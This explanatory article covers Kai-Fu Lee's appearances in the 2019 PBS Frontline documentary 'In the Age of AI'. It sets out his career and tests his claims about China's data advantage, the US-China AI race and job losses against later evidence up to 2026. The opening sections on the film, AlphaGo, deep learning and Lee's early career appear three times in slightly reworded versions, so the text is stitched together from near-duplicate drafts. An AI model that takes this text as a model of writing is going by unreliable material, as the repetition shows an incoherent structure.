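# Kai-Fu Lee in the PBS Frontline documentary "In the Age of AI" (2019)

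## What is "In the Age of AI", and where does Kai-Fu Lee appear in it?

Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019) is a documentary about artificial intelligence and its effects on work, privacy and the rivalry between the United States and China. The Boston station WGBH produces Frontline, the investigative documentary series of PBS, the American public broadcaster. David Fanning and Neil Docherty wrote, produced and directed the film, and Will Lyman narrates it. PBS first showed the film, which runs an hour and 54 minutes, as a two-hour special on 5 November 2019. One of the main speakers is Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese start-ups. A few days before the broadcast, Frontline (2019) said the film would follow Lee for an inside look at that start-up world.

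After a prologue about a board game, the narrator introduces "five stories about how artificial intelligence is changing our world". PBS's transcript has no titles for the stories, so the ones used here come from the U.S. Department of State's *In the Age of A.I. Movie Kit for American Spaces*, a discussion guide for screenings. "China has a Plan" is set among Beijing's young technology companies. "The Promise" covers a start-up that runs self-driving trucks through the American Southwest and two researchers in Boston who use AI to predict breast cancer. "The Future of Work" is largely about Saginaw, Michigan, a car-making town that has lost most of its factory jobs. "The Surveillance Capitalists" is about how Google and Facebook use their users' data. "The Surveillance State" is about how the Chinese government uses cameras and facial recognition, especially against the Muslim Uighurs of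 Xinjiang.

### AlphaGo and deep learning

The board game in the prologue is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. It has too many lines of play for any computer to search them all, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol (no relation to Kai-Fu Lee). The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that AlphaGo won four games to one. The win came a decade earlier than many people had predicted, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

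AlphaGo used deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules of Go and a database of past games, but no instructions on what a good move looks like. The program guessed at moves, and after a bad guess an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers slightly so that the better move would score higher next time. CBMM (2016), a research centre at MIT, described a second method, reinforcement learning, in which the program keeps playing and training favours whatever led to wins. This is how a program trained on human games could find a move that no human expected. One commentator thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported the same day that several of the program's apparent errors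 in that game later worked to its advantage.

The narrator says that deep learning "mimics the neural networks of the human brain". Lee was more guarded in *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*, where he told the podcast host Zuckerman that it is a pattern-recognition engine and, except in name, "not human intelligence at all". He described it as a different kind of mathematical brain that needs far more examples than a person does and excels only at narrow tasks.

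## What is "In the Age of AI", and where does Kai-Fu Lee appear in it?

Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019) is a documentary about artificial intelligence and its effects on work, privacy and the rivalry between the United States and China. The Boston station WGBH produces Frontline, the investigative documentary series of the American public broadcaster PBS. David Fanning and Neil Docherty wrote, produced and directed the film, and Will Lyman narrates it. It runs an hour and 54 minutes, and PBS first showed it as a two-hour special on Tuesday 5 November 2019. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese start-ups, is one of the main speakers. A few days before the broadcast, Frontline (2019) said the film would follow Lee for an inside look at that start-up world.

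After a prologue about a board game, the narrator introduces "five stories about how artificial intelligence is changing our world". PBS's transcript doesn't title them, so the titles here come from the U.S. Department of State's *In the Age of A.I. Movie Kit for American Spaces*, a discussion guide for screenings. "China has a Plan" is set mostly among Beijing's young technology companies. "The Promise" covers a start-up that runs self-driving trucks through the American Southwest and two Boston researchers who use AI to predict breast cancer. "The Future of Work" is largely about Saginaw, Michigan, a car-making town that has lost many of its factory jobs. "The Surveillance Capitalists" is about what Google and Facebook do with their users' data, and "The Surveillance State" is about the Chinese government's use of cameras and facial recognition, especially against the Muslim Uighurs of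 Xinjiang.

### AlphaGo and deep learning

The board game in the prologue is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. It allows so many lines of play that no computer can search them all, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol (no relation to Kai-Fu Lee). The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that AlphaGo won four games to one. Many people had expected such a win to take another decade, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

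AlphaGo ran on deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules of Go and a database of past games, but no instructions on what a good move looks like. The program guessed moves, and after a bad guess an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers slightly to favour the better move next time. CBMM (2016), a research centre at MIT, also pointed to reinforcement learning, in which the program keeps playing and training favours whatever led to wins. This is how a program trained on human games could find a move that no human expected. In the second game, one commentator thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported the same day that some of the program's surprising moves in that game, which many commentators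 had suspected were errors, later gave it an advantage.

The narrator says that deep learning "mimics the neural networks of the human brain". Lee was more guarded with the podcast host Zuckerman in *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*. He described deep learning as a big pattern-recognition engine that "actually isn't human intelligence at all", needs many more examples than a person does, and beats people only at narrow tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the record of a talk in New York, he also explained why having many layers helps. The networks he had studied as a student had one or two, and an engineer had to decide beforehand which facts mattered, such as income for a loan. With enough layers, the engineer can include everything, even the charge left in the applicant's phone, and use training to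 find what predicts default. The film also mentions phone battery level, in a scene at a Chinese lending company.

### Lee's career up to the film

Lee had worked on AI since his student days. He comes from Taiwan, and his parents sent him to school in Tennessee. He earned a degree in computer science at Columbia in 1983 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1988. At Carnegie Mellon he developed Sphinx, which Zuckerman describes as the first system to recognise continuous speech from any speaker. People could use it without pausing between words or first training it on their own voice. Lee joined Apple in 1990. Fanning and Docherty include an old television clip in which Lee, then 31, tells a computer that responds to the name "Casper" to copy, paste and set text in 72-point italics.

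Lee joined Microsoft in 1998 and set up the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia. His move to Google in 2005 led to a five-month legal battle between the two companies. He ran Google China for the next four years, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google's market share rose from 9 to 24 per cent in that time. He left in September 2009, a few months before Google pulled out of China.

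That same year he founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that backs companies "in their riskiest early years", according to ChinaFile's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*. By September 2018 it managed $1.7 billion, according to O'Reilly's *Fireside chat with Tim O'Reilly and Kai-Fu Lee* (2018). Lee was an obvious choice for a film about both countries because he had built the technology for American companies, run Chinese operations for two of them, and then financed the local firms that were catching up.

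Lee had also published a new book, *AI Superpowers*, in 2018. The title refers to the United States and China, the two countries that he thinks dominate AI. He argues that America leads in research, but that deep learning is now well understood and the contest has moved on to implementation, which means putting known methods to commercial use. At this stage, he thinks China's data, engineers, tenacious founders and government support count for more than a few brilliant scientists. The other half of the book is about work. Lee predicts that AI will take over routine jobs, and he wants people to move into jobs that depend on human warmth, such as nursing and teaching.

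Lee's argument about China assumes no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was making this assumption, that he "may very well be wrong" about it, and that the United States would probably be ahead if such a breakthrough came. He does not mention this in the film.

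## What is "In the Age of AI", and where does Kai-Fu Lee appear in it?

*In the Age of AI* (2019) is a documentary about artificial intelligence and its effects on work, privacy and the rivalry between the United States and China. It is part of Frontline, the investigative documentary series that the Boston station WGBH produces for PBS, the American public broadcaster. David Fanning and Neil Docherty wrote, produced and directed the film, and Will Lyman narrates it. PBS first showed it on 5 November 2019 as a two-hour special, with a running time of an hour and 54 minutes. One of the main speakers is Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese start-ups. A few days before the broadcast, Frontline (2019) said the film would follow Lee for an inside look at the Chinese start-up world.

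After a prologue about a board game, the narrator introduces "five stories about how artificial intelligence is changing our world". The titles used here come from the U.S. Department of State's *In the Age of A.I. Movie Kit for American Spaces*, a discussion guide for screenings, because PBS's transcript doesn't include any. "China has a Plan" is set mostly among Beijing's young technology companies. "The Promise" covers a U.S. start-up that runs self-driving trucks through the Southwest and two researchers in Boston who use AI to predict breast cancer. "The Future of Work" is largely about Saginaw, Michigan, a car-making town that has lost many of its factory jobs. "The Surveillance Capitalists" is about what Google and Facebook do with their users' data, and "The Surveillance State" is about the Chinese government's use of cameras and facial recognition, especially against the Muslim Uighurs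 of Xinjiang.

### AlphaGo and deep learning

The board game in the prologue is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. It allows so many lines of play that no computer can search them all, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol (no relation to Kai-Fu Lee). The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that AlphaGo won four games to one. Many people had expected such a win to take another decade, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

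AlphaGo used deep learning, a method in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules of Go and a database of past games, but no instructions on what a good move looks like. When the program chose a bad move, an automatic procedure adjusted the numbers slightly to make the better move more likely next time. CBMM (2016), a research centre at MIT, also named reinforcement learning, in which the program keeps playing and training favours whatever led to wins. This is how a program trained on human games could produce a move that no human expected. One commentator thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported the same day that some of the program's surprising moves, which many commentators had taken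 for errors, later gave it an advantage.

The film's narrator says that deep learning "mimics the neural networks of the human brain". Lee was more guarded with the podcast host Zuckerman in *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*. He described it as a big pattern-recognition engine that "actually isn't human intelligence at all", needs many more examples than a person does, and beats people only at narrow tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the record of a talk in New York, he also explained why having many layers helps. The networks he had studied as a student had one or two layers, and an engineer had to decide beforehand which facts mattered, such as income for a loan. With enough layers, the engineer can include everything, even the charge left in the applicant's phone, and training determines which facts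 predict default. The phone battery example also appears in the film, in a scene at a Chinese lending company.

### Lee's career up to the film

Lee had worked on AI since his student days, long before there was much money in it. He comes from Taiwan, and his parents sent him to school in Tennessee. He earned a degree in computer science at Columbia in 1983 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1988. At Carnegie Mellon he developed Sphinx, by Zuckerman's account the first system to recognise continuous speech from any speaker, so people did not have to pause between words or train the program on their own voice first. In 1990 he joined Apple. Fanning and Docherty found a television clip in which Lee, then 31, orders a computer that answers to "Casper" to copy, paste and set text in 72-point italics.

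He joined Microsoft in 1998 and set up the lab that became Microsoft Research Asia. His move to Google in 2005 set off a five-month legal battle between the two companies. He ran Google China for the next four years, during which, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's market share there rose from 9 to 24 per cent. He left in September 2009, a few months before Google pulled out of the country.

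That same year he founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that backs start-ups "in their riskiest early years", according to ChinaFile's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*. O'Reilly's *Fireside chat with Tim O'Reilly and Kai-Fu Lee* (2018) reports that the firm managed 1.7 billion dollars by September 2018. Lee was an obvious person to interview for a film about both countries because he had built the technology for American companies, run Chinese outposts for two of them, and then financed the Chinese firms that were catching up.

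Lee had also published a book, *AI Superpowers*, in 2018. The title refers to the United States and China, which he thinks dominate AI. He argues that America leads in research, but that deep learning is now well understood and the contest has moved to what he calls implementation, the commercial use of known methods. At this stage, he says, China's data, engineers, tenacious founders and government support matter more than a few brilliant scientists. Lee also predicts that AI will take over routine jobs, and he wants people to move into jobs that depend on human warmth, such as nursing and teaching.

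Lee's argument about China assumes that there will be no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if such a breakthrough came. He mentions neither the assumption nor these caveats in the film.

### His appearances in order

Lee is first heard before the title of Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019), in an opening montage that is in the broadcast version's captions but missing from PBS's transcript. He has two lines in the montage. In one he compares China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil, and in the other he says about half of all jobs are under some threat from AI. Both lines return later in the film.

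In the prologue, Lee says that he was one of the commentators on the Go match, that "humans could not fathom" move 37, and that people will remember AlphaGo's win as the moment when AI matured and everybody wanted a part of it. The only source for his role as a commentator is his own statement. The British Go Association names the commentators on two English-language streams, and Lee is not among them, so he was presumably speaking to viewers in China.

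For "China has a Plan", the crew visited Sinovation, where Lee counts off the "unicorns" in its portfolio, companies worth a billion dollars or more. He says China's top founders could compete with any in the world. He also argues that China has a data advantage, and that a country with more records of user behaviour will build better AI. His last remark in this story leads into a visit to Megvii, a facial-recognition company he invested in early.

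Lee is absent from "The Promise". The transcript has no titles, so where each story begins and ends is a matter of judgement, but he has no lines between the Megvii visit and the film's return to Silicon Valley. That part of the film covers the trucks, the mammograms and a truck driver's family in Michigan. Americans such as the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee, who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, therefore present the film's most hopeful part.

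Lee appears again in "The Future of Work", speaking at Wired 25, a San Francisco festival for the 25th anniversary of the technology magazine *Wired*. On stage he calls it a myth that AI will enslave people. In interviews he warns about AI's effect on jobs and responds to the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who thinks this wave of automation will turn out like earlier ones. Later in the story, after the scenes in Saginaw, Lee says that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor and "tear the society apart".

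Lee appears in "The Surveillance Capitalists" only at the start. He calls AI "the ultimate tool of wealth creation" and explains that a company gives the program an objective function, a quantity to maximise, which at first will simply be money. Facebook, Google and Amazon hold so much data on their users that they can do this better than any smaller rival. The Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff and other critics then take up the subject, and Lee does not return for a long time.

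Lee reappears near the end of "The Surveillance State", on his book tour, where he teases a man for borrowing *AI Superpowers* instead of buying it, then has someone fetch him a copy. He says that China is "quickly catching up", and that if people handle the next 20 years well, AI will free them from routine work. In his last appearance, he answers a question about governments that use AI for social control, calling it a tricky issue for every country and saying he expects every country to be tempted to go too far. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, has the film's closing words.

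### When he said it

Much of what Lee says was about a year old when PBS broadcast it. He speaks twice of the past two and a half years, and the second time he counts from the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which he calls China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The match ended on 15 March 2016, which dates his remarks to around September 2018.

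Counting back from the broadcast would instead give May 2017, the month AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Lee even tells the Sputnik story about that defeat in his conversation with Zuckerman. But in the film he names Lee Sedol, and his schedule also fits 2018. He was in Santa Clara on 26 September 2018 for the Commonwealth Club's *Kai Fu Lee* (2018) and in New York on 2 October, as The China Project's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2018) shows, both times to talk about the book. In a radio interview that WWFM (2018) carried on 24 September, he said that AI was "past the era of research" and that China had far more data, which is close to what he tells Frontline. The narrator also places Wired 25 in 2018.

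This does not date everything Lee says in the film. The stage appearance and a clip from the business channel CNBC are separate recordings, and the narrator mentions interviews "around the event and beyond". Lee's answer about government surveillance contains no clue to when it was recorded.

The narration is newer, but a viewer cannot tell this from the editing. Shortly before it shows the book tour, the film covers the December 2018 arrest in Canada of an executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and the US government's blacklisting of Megvii and seven other companies in October 2019. Lee's remark about China catching up comes after both, and he sounds as if he has watched the US and China fall out, but he most likely made the remark before either event.

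## What did Lee say about China, the United States and data, and has it held up?

Lee tells Frontline that China is "the best place for AI implementation today". He believes the competition has shifted from research to implementation, which requires data. In his view, China has more data than any other country, so Chinese companies should end up with the better AI.

Lee says China has three to four times as many users as the United States, 50 times the mobile payments, 10 times the food deliveries and 300 times the shared bicycle rides. He puts the total at "maybe 10 times more data". He also says that data matters more than the researcher's brilliance, and that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". On WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), he was slightly more careful, saying China was "going to be" the new Saudi Arabia.

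A viewer can't work out the tenfold figure from the other figures. Lee explained at the Council on Foreign Relations that China has three to four times as many users, and that each leaves three to four times as many records because people there do almost everything by phone. Multiplying the two factors gives 9 to 16. The first factor is accurate. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, counted 1.4 billion mobile users in China and 417 million in the United States. Lee gave no source for the second factor, so the tenfold figure is a rough guess.

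### What the data is good for

The film's best evidence for Lee's argument comes right after he speaks, when it turns to an online lender called Smart Finance. Customers fill in a form on their phones and get a decision in an average of eight seconds. The narrator says the lender's program assesses 5,000 personal features in that time. The founder, Jiao Ke, estimates that a bank looks at about ten.

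Lending suits deep learning because borrowers either repay or they don't, so every past loan gives the program a clear outcome to learn from. With 5,000 features, the program also needs a lot of loans, because in a small sample some features will correlate with default by chance. These chance correlations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of loans, so if a lender has ten times as many loans as its rival, they will be about a third the size. That is a useful advantage, but it doesn't make the AI ten times better, and each additional loan helps less than the one before. Lee said something similar in New York, that with every extra loan the default rate "goes down a tiny little bit".

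Loan records help with lending and little else. A bicycle company can use its ride records to decide where to leave its bicycles, and a lender might find them useful for judging borrowers. They would be almost useless to a program that reads language, because they contain places, times and sensor readings but no sentences. In 2024 Lee told the Economic Club of New York that AI of this kind had needed retraining for every new domain. If so, it makes little sense to add up a country's payments, takeaways and bicycle rides. No single company holds all these records anyway, because each belongs to the app in which the user made it, as Lee pointed out in 2018.

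*Messier than Oil*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia and raises a similar doubt about the military value of commercial data. The Chinese government can requisition such data for military use, but according to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report, it is often useless for that purpose.

### Two critics and Lee's reply

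Less than four months before the broadcast, the analyst Matt Sheehan examined the data argument in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He compared the two countries on five dimensions of data: quantity, depth (how many sides of a person's life it covers), quality, diversity and access. He gave China the lead in depth, and also in access, because its city governments share data from public cameras with companies. He gave the United States the lead in diversity, and also in quality, because its hospitals and firms had digitised their records earlier. On quantity, he thought the usual claim about China was misleading. WeChat, the multipurpose Chinese app, had 1.1 billion users, few of them abroad, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide.

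Lee had already answered a version of this in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, and that answer is the best defence he has given. He conceded that Google probably had more users than Tencent, which owns WeChat. But he said that Google's data from Estonia may not help it in India, and that it may be better to know a lot about people who share a language, a culture and a way of paying. The average Chinese internet user spent half their time online in WeChat, which combines the functions of Facebook, Uber, PayPal, Amazon and a dozen other American apps.

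This is convincing for a company that sells to Chinese people, but less so for one that wants to sell AI abroad. Sheehan gives the example of a facial-recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces, which may work poorly in Ethiopia or Norway.

Ding scored both countries on chips, data, research and commercial activity, using their shares of the world total. China led only in data and scored 17 overall, against 33 for the United States. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, believed like Lee that data would outweigh everything else. To test this, Ding calculated that data would have to count for over four times as much as each of the other three drivers for China to be ahead overall. (The method in his footnote gives a little over five.) Ding admitted that his measures were rough. But China scored well behind even though the data measure, a count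 of mobile users, favors it by leaving out all of Facebook's and Google's users abroad.

### The breakthrough that did come

The first step of Lee's argument, that the era of research was over, has held up worst. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, more than a year before he gave these interviews. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lee told the Economic Club of New York that he often describes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as "the most important technology revolution in human history". That description is hard to square with the defence that his premise still holds because a language model is just a much bigger form of deep learning. However, Lee had allowed for such a breakthrough, and the United States did take the lead, as he had expected.

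Language models need enormous amounts of data, so Lee was right that data would stay important. But they learn largely from text that developers scrape from the internet, where Chinese companies have no special advantage and may even be at a disadvantage. Ding points out in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Beijing's draft rules of April 2023 required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is difficult for text from all over the web. The government later relaxed some of these rules.

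Ding also doubts that China is especially good at implementation. He agrees that it has done very well with consumer services such as mobile payments, but finds most other businesses slow to adopt new technology. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their business. These figures are old, and MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports high local adoption of language models. Still, Lee's examples in the film (payments, takeaways and bicycles) are all consumer services, which even Ding thinks China does well.

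### Copycats and self-driving cars

Lee says in the film that Chinese companies "started as copycats" but have spent 15 years developing their own kind of entrepreneurship, which is "tenacious, very fast, winner-take-all". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they began by copying because only 0.2 per cent of China was online in 1996, so founders had nowhere to learn from but America. Some never got past copying, but others learned to build a product and beat a competitor, and then created businesses that Silicon Valley didn't have. He thought young Chinese founders were now learning from both countries, while Americans who looked only at Silicon Valley were missing half the lessons.

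He was less consistent about how far China had come. In the film he says it has gone from "copycat laggard" to "nearly as good as the U.S. in technology". In New York he said China was arguably ahead in making money from AI, but its technology was "still substantially behind". When the film turns to who is ahead, he says more vaguely that China is "quickly catching up", and this claim has held up best of the three.

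Lee expects the United States to be the first to deploy self-driving cars and China perhaps to be the first to make them popular. "It's 50-50 right now," he says. In his view, the United States has better technology, while China has a larger market and a government that is building a highway with sensors in it and a new city, the size of Chicago, for autonomous traffic. He told IEEE Spectrum that if American unions held back self-driving trucks, Chinese companies would collect the test data instead and eventually export the result.

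Lee was right about deployment. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and Baidu received its first permits for a paid driverless service in August 2022. Popularity is harder to judge. Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu reported reaching the same weekly number at the end of October 2025. These are not national totals, since other Chinese firms also run robotaxis, but they don't indicate that China's larger market had made robotaxis more popular there by then.

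On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, Lee himself questioned whether Tesla could make its cars fully autonomous just by collecting more driving data. He thought it would also need hand-built expert systems and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in the film that data matters more than the researcher.

### What China planned in 2017

The film puts Lee's optimism next to a government target. According to the narrator, Xi Jinping told foreign diplomats in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The 2030 date is correct, but the rest of the narrator's account is imprecise.

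The footage is from a different occasion. It matches *President Xi's speech at opening of Belt and Road forum* (2017), which Xi gave on 14 May, two months before the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI plan on 20 July. The line about beginnings being difficult refers to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In the other line that the film uses, Xi names artificial intelligence as one of several fields in which he wanted countries to cooperate.

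DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is a full translation, and its targets differ from the film's:

| Year | Target in the State Council's plan | Size of core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan |
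| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level; China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

So the year for catching up was 2020, and none of the targets mentions the United States. The filmmakers simplified the plan, and so did Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), which turned "some technologies" into the whole field the day after the plan came out. China did not draw level with the United States by 2025, but the State Council could reasonably claim success because its target covered only "some technologies and applications".

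The plan also contains a more balanced version of Lee's argument. The State Council counted "massive data resources" among China's advantages but said the country lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough top researchers. Lee never mentions chips in the film. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the plan had set a tone and that he knew of no State Council money attached to it. Banks read it and became more willing to buy AI software, including from companies in which he had invested.

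### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models are now close behind the American ones, though how close depends on the test. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

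American companies have since released stronger models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reports that Lee himself puts the Chinese models six to 12 months behind and considers the United States "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

The American lead has little to do with records of user behaviour. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese AI chips do not yet perform as well as Nvidia's and that hardware problems hold back wider use of Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on "far, far fewer resources". It lists data as one of several things Moonshot scaled up to build K3, along with algorithms, architecture, tools and training environments.

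Sheehan anticipated this in 2019, when he wrote that if programs learned to generate their own training data, user data would become less valuable and advanced chips and research talent more valuable. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program shown at the start of the film.

Lee now seems to accept much of this. He told *Fortune* in November 2026 that American companies have good reasons to spend so heavily, including attracting the world's best researchers and giving them enough computing power to experiment. In 2018 he had said that the best way to improve an AI was to get more data, not "to go hire three brilliant scientists". He also now distinguishes more between parts of the field. VentureBeat reported that at a TED conference in October 2025 he expected China to dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing, and the United States to stay ahead in research and in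 AI for businesses.

### Is it a race?

Some critics reject the whole comparison. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The rivalry may still be real, but this promotion is a good reason to ask who benefits from calling it a race.

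In 2018, Ding raised a more practical objection, that the two industries overlapped. American investors took part in 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, up from five the year before, and Chinese investors took part in 31 deals with American ones. Researchers from both countries also wrote papers together. The film's narrator reports that Lee, too, wants the two countries to cooperate, although talk of a "Sputnik moment" and of catching up does little to discourage viewers from picturing a race.

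Lee now argues that Chinese companies are not trying to win an AI race. He told *Fortune* that they exist to make money, and that market competition, not a government campaign against America, led them to release open-weight models. He has an interest in saying so, since he founded a Chinese AI company, 01.AI, in 2023. Chinese models do still threaten American companies' business. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to justify their prices if cheap models that businesses can control themselves do most of what those businesses need.

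The government is more involved than Lee suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, the year Xi called for "independent, controllable" AI hardware and software. A founder can take that money purely to make a profit and still help Beijing depend less on American technology.

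## What did Lee say about jobs and inequality, and has it held up?

Lee predicts in the film that "about 50% of jobs will be somewhat or extremely threatened by AI" within about 15 years. He made the forecast around the time of the Wired 25 festival in October 2018, so the 15 years end in about 2033. The forecast is milder than the 50% figure suggests, because a threatened job is one that AI could take over in part or in full, and "somewhat" includes many people who will keep their jobs but do them differently.

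People who argue about such forecasts tend to mix up four quantities. The number of jobs threatened is the loosest. Technically automatable jobs are those that machines could do entirely, whether or not any employer buys the machines. Displacement means that someone loses a job to a machine. Net unemployment counts only the people still out of work after the displaced have looked for something else. Displacement can far exceed net unemployment. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, cites a McKinsey report that forecasts that the American economy will displace about 36 million jobs by 2035, more than a fifth of today's total, and create about 41 million. But McKinsey thinks only about one displaced worker in seven will have a smooth path to a new job.

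### Lee's other numbers

Lee has used roughly the same number for several of these quantities. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and he later said this would happen within ten years (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). This forecast of displacement is by far his boldest claim on the subject. In March 2024 he called it "uncannily accurate", but with a year left, far fewer than half of the world's jobs have disappeared.

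Lee is more careful in *AI Superpowers*, where he writes that AI will "technically be able to replace" 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs within 15 years. His friend James McGregor, in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, expected reviewers to seize on the number and urged them not to overlook the word "technical". At least one review, Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract*, did overlook it. It compared the figure with the 24.9 per cent unemployment of 1933 and concluded that the Great Depression was only half as bad as what Lee thought possible.

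On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, in an exchange published in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Lee says that automation will displace about 40 per cent of the world's jobs in 15 years. When the interviewer repeats the word "displaced", he corrects it: "I would say displaceable." CBS broadcast the interview in January 2019, but in early October 2018 Lee had told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would air that Sunday. He therefore gave the 40 per cent figure before, or at about the same time as, he gave Frontline the figure of 50 per cent, so the lower figure is not a change of mind.

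The film's narrator also quotes a figure of 47 per cent, from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. All five fit on one scale:

| Forecast | Share of jobs | What it counts | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47%, US | Technically automatable | No date |
| Lee on CNBC, 2017 | 50%, world | Displaced | 2027 |
| *AI Superpowers*, 2018 | 40–50%, US | Technically automatable | 2033 |
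| Lee on *60 Minutes*, 2019 | 40%, world | "Displaceable" | About 2033 |
| Lee in the film, 2019 | 50% | Threatened, in part or in full | About 2033 |

Lee isn't firm about the dates either. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was "debatable" whether the jobs would go in 15, 20 or 30 years. In an article in MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work*, he wrote that AI and robots would soon do half of our job *tasks* better and almost for free. That is different from saying the jobs will go, because if those tasks were spread evenly across jobs, every job would change but none would have to disappear.

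### Where the 47 per cent came from

Frey and Osborne, both at Oxford, asked machine-learning experts whether computers could do the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They used the answers to train an algorithm to estimate how easily a job could be automated, based on features such as how much negotiating or customer care it involves. The algorithm then scored another 632 occupations. The 702 occupations covered 97 per cent of the American workforce, and 47 per cent of workers were in occupations with high scores.

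Osborne and Frey (2018) say in *Automation and the future of work* that their 47 per cent figure "wasn't even a prediction", because they had estimated what machines could do, not how soon employers would use them. Frey tells Frontline the same thing, and the narrator repeats the warning. But Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper did suggest a decade or two as a possible timescale, which may be why even critical papers such as *Behind the headline number* give the 47 per cent a window of 10 to 20 years.

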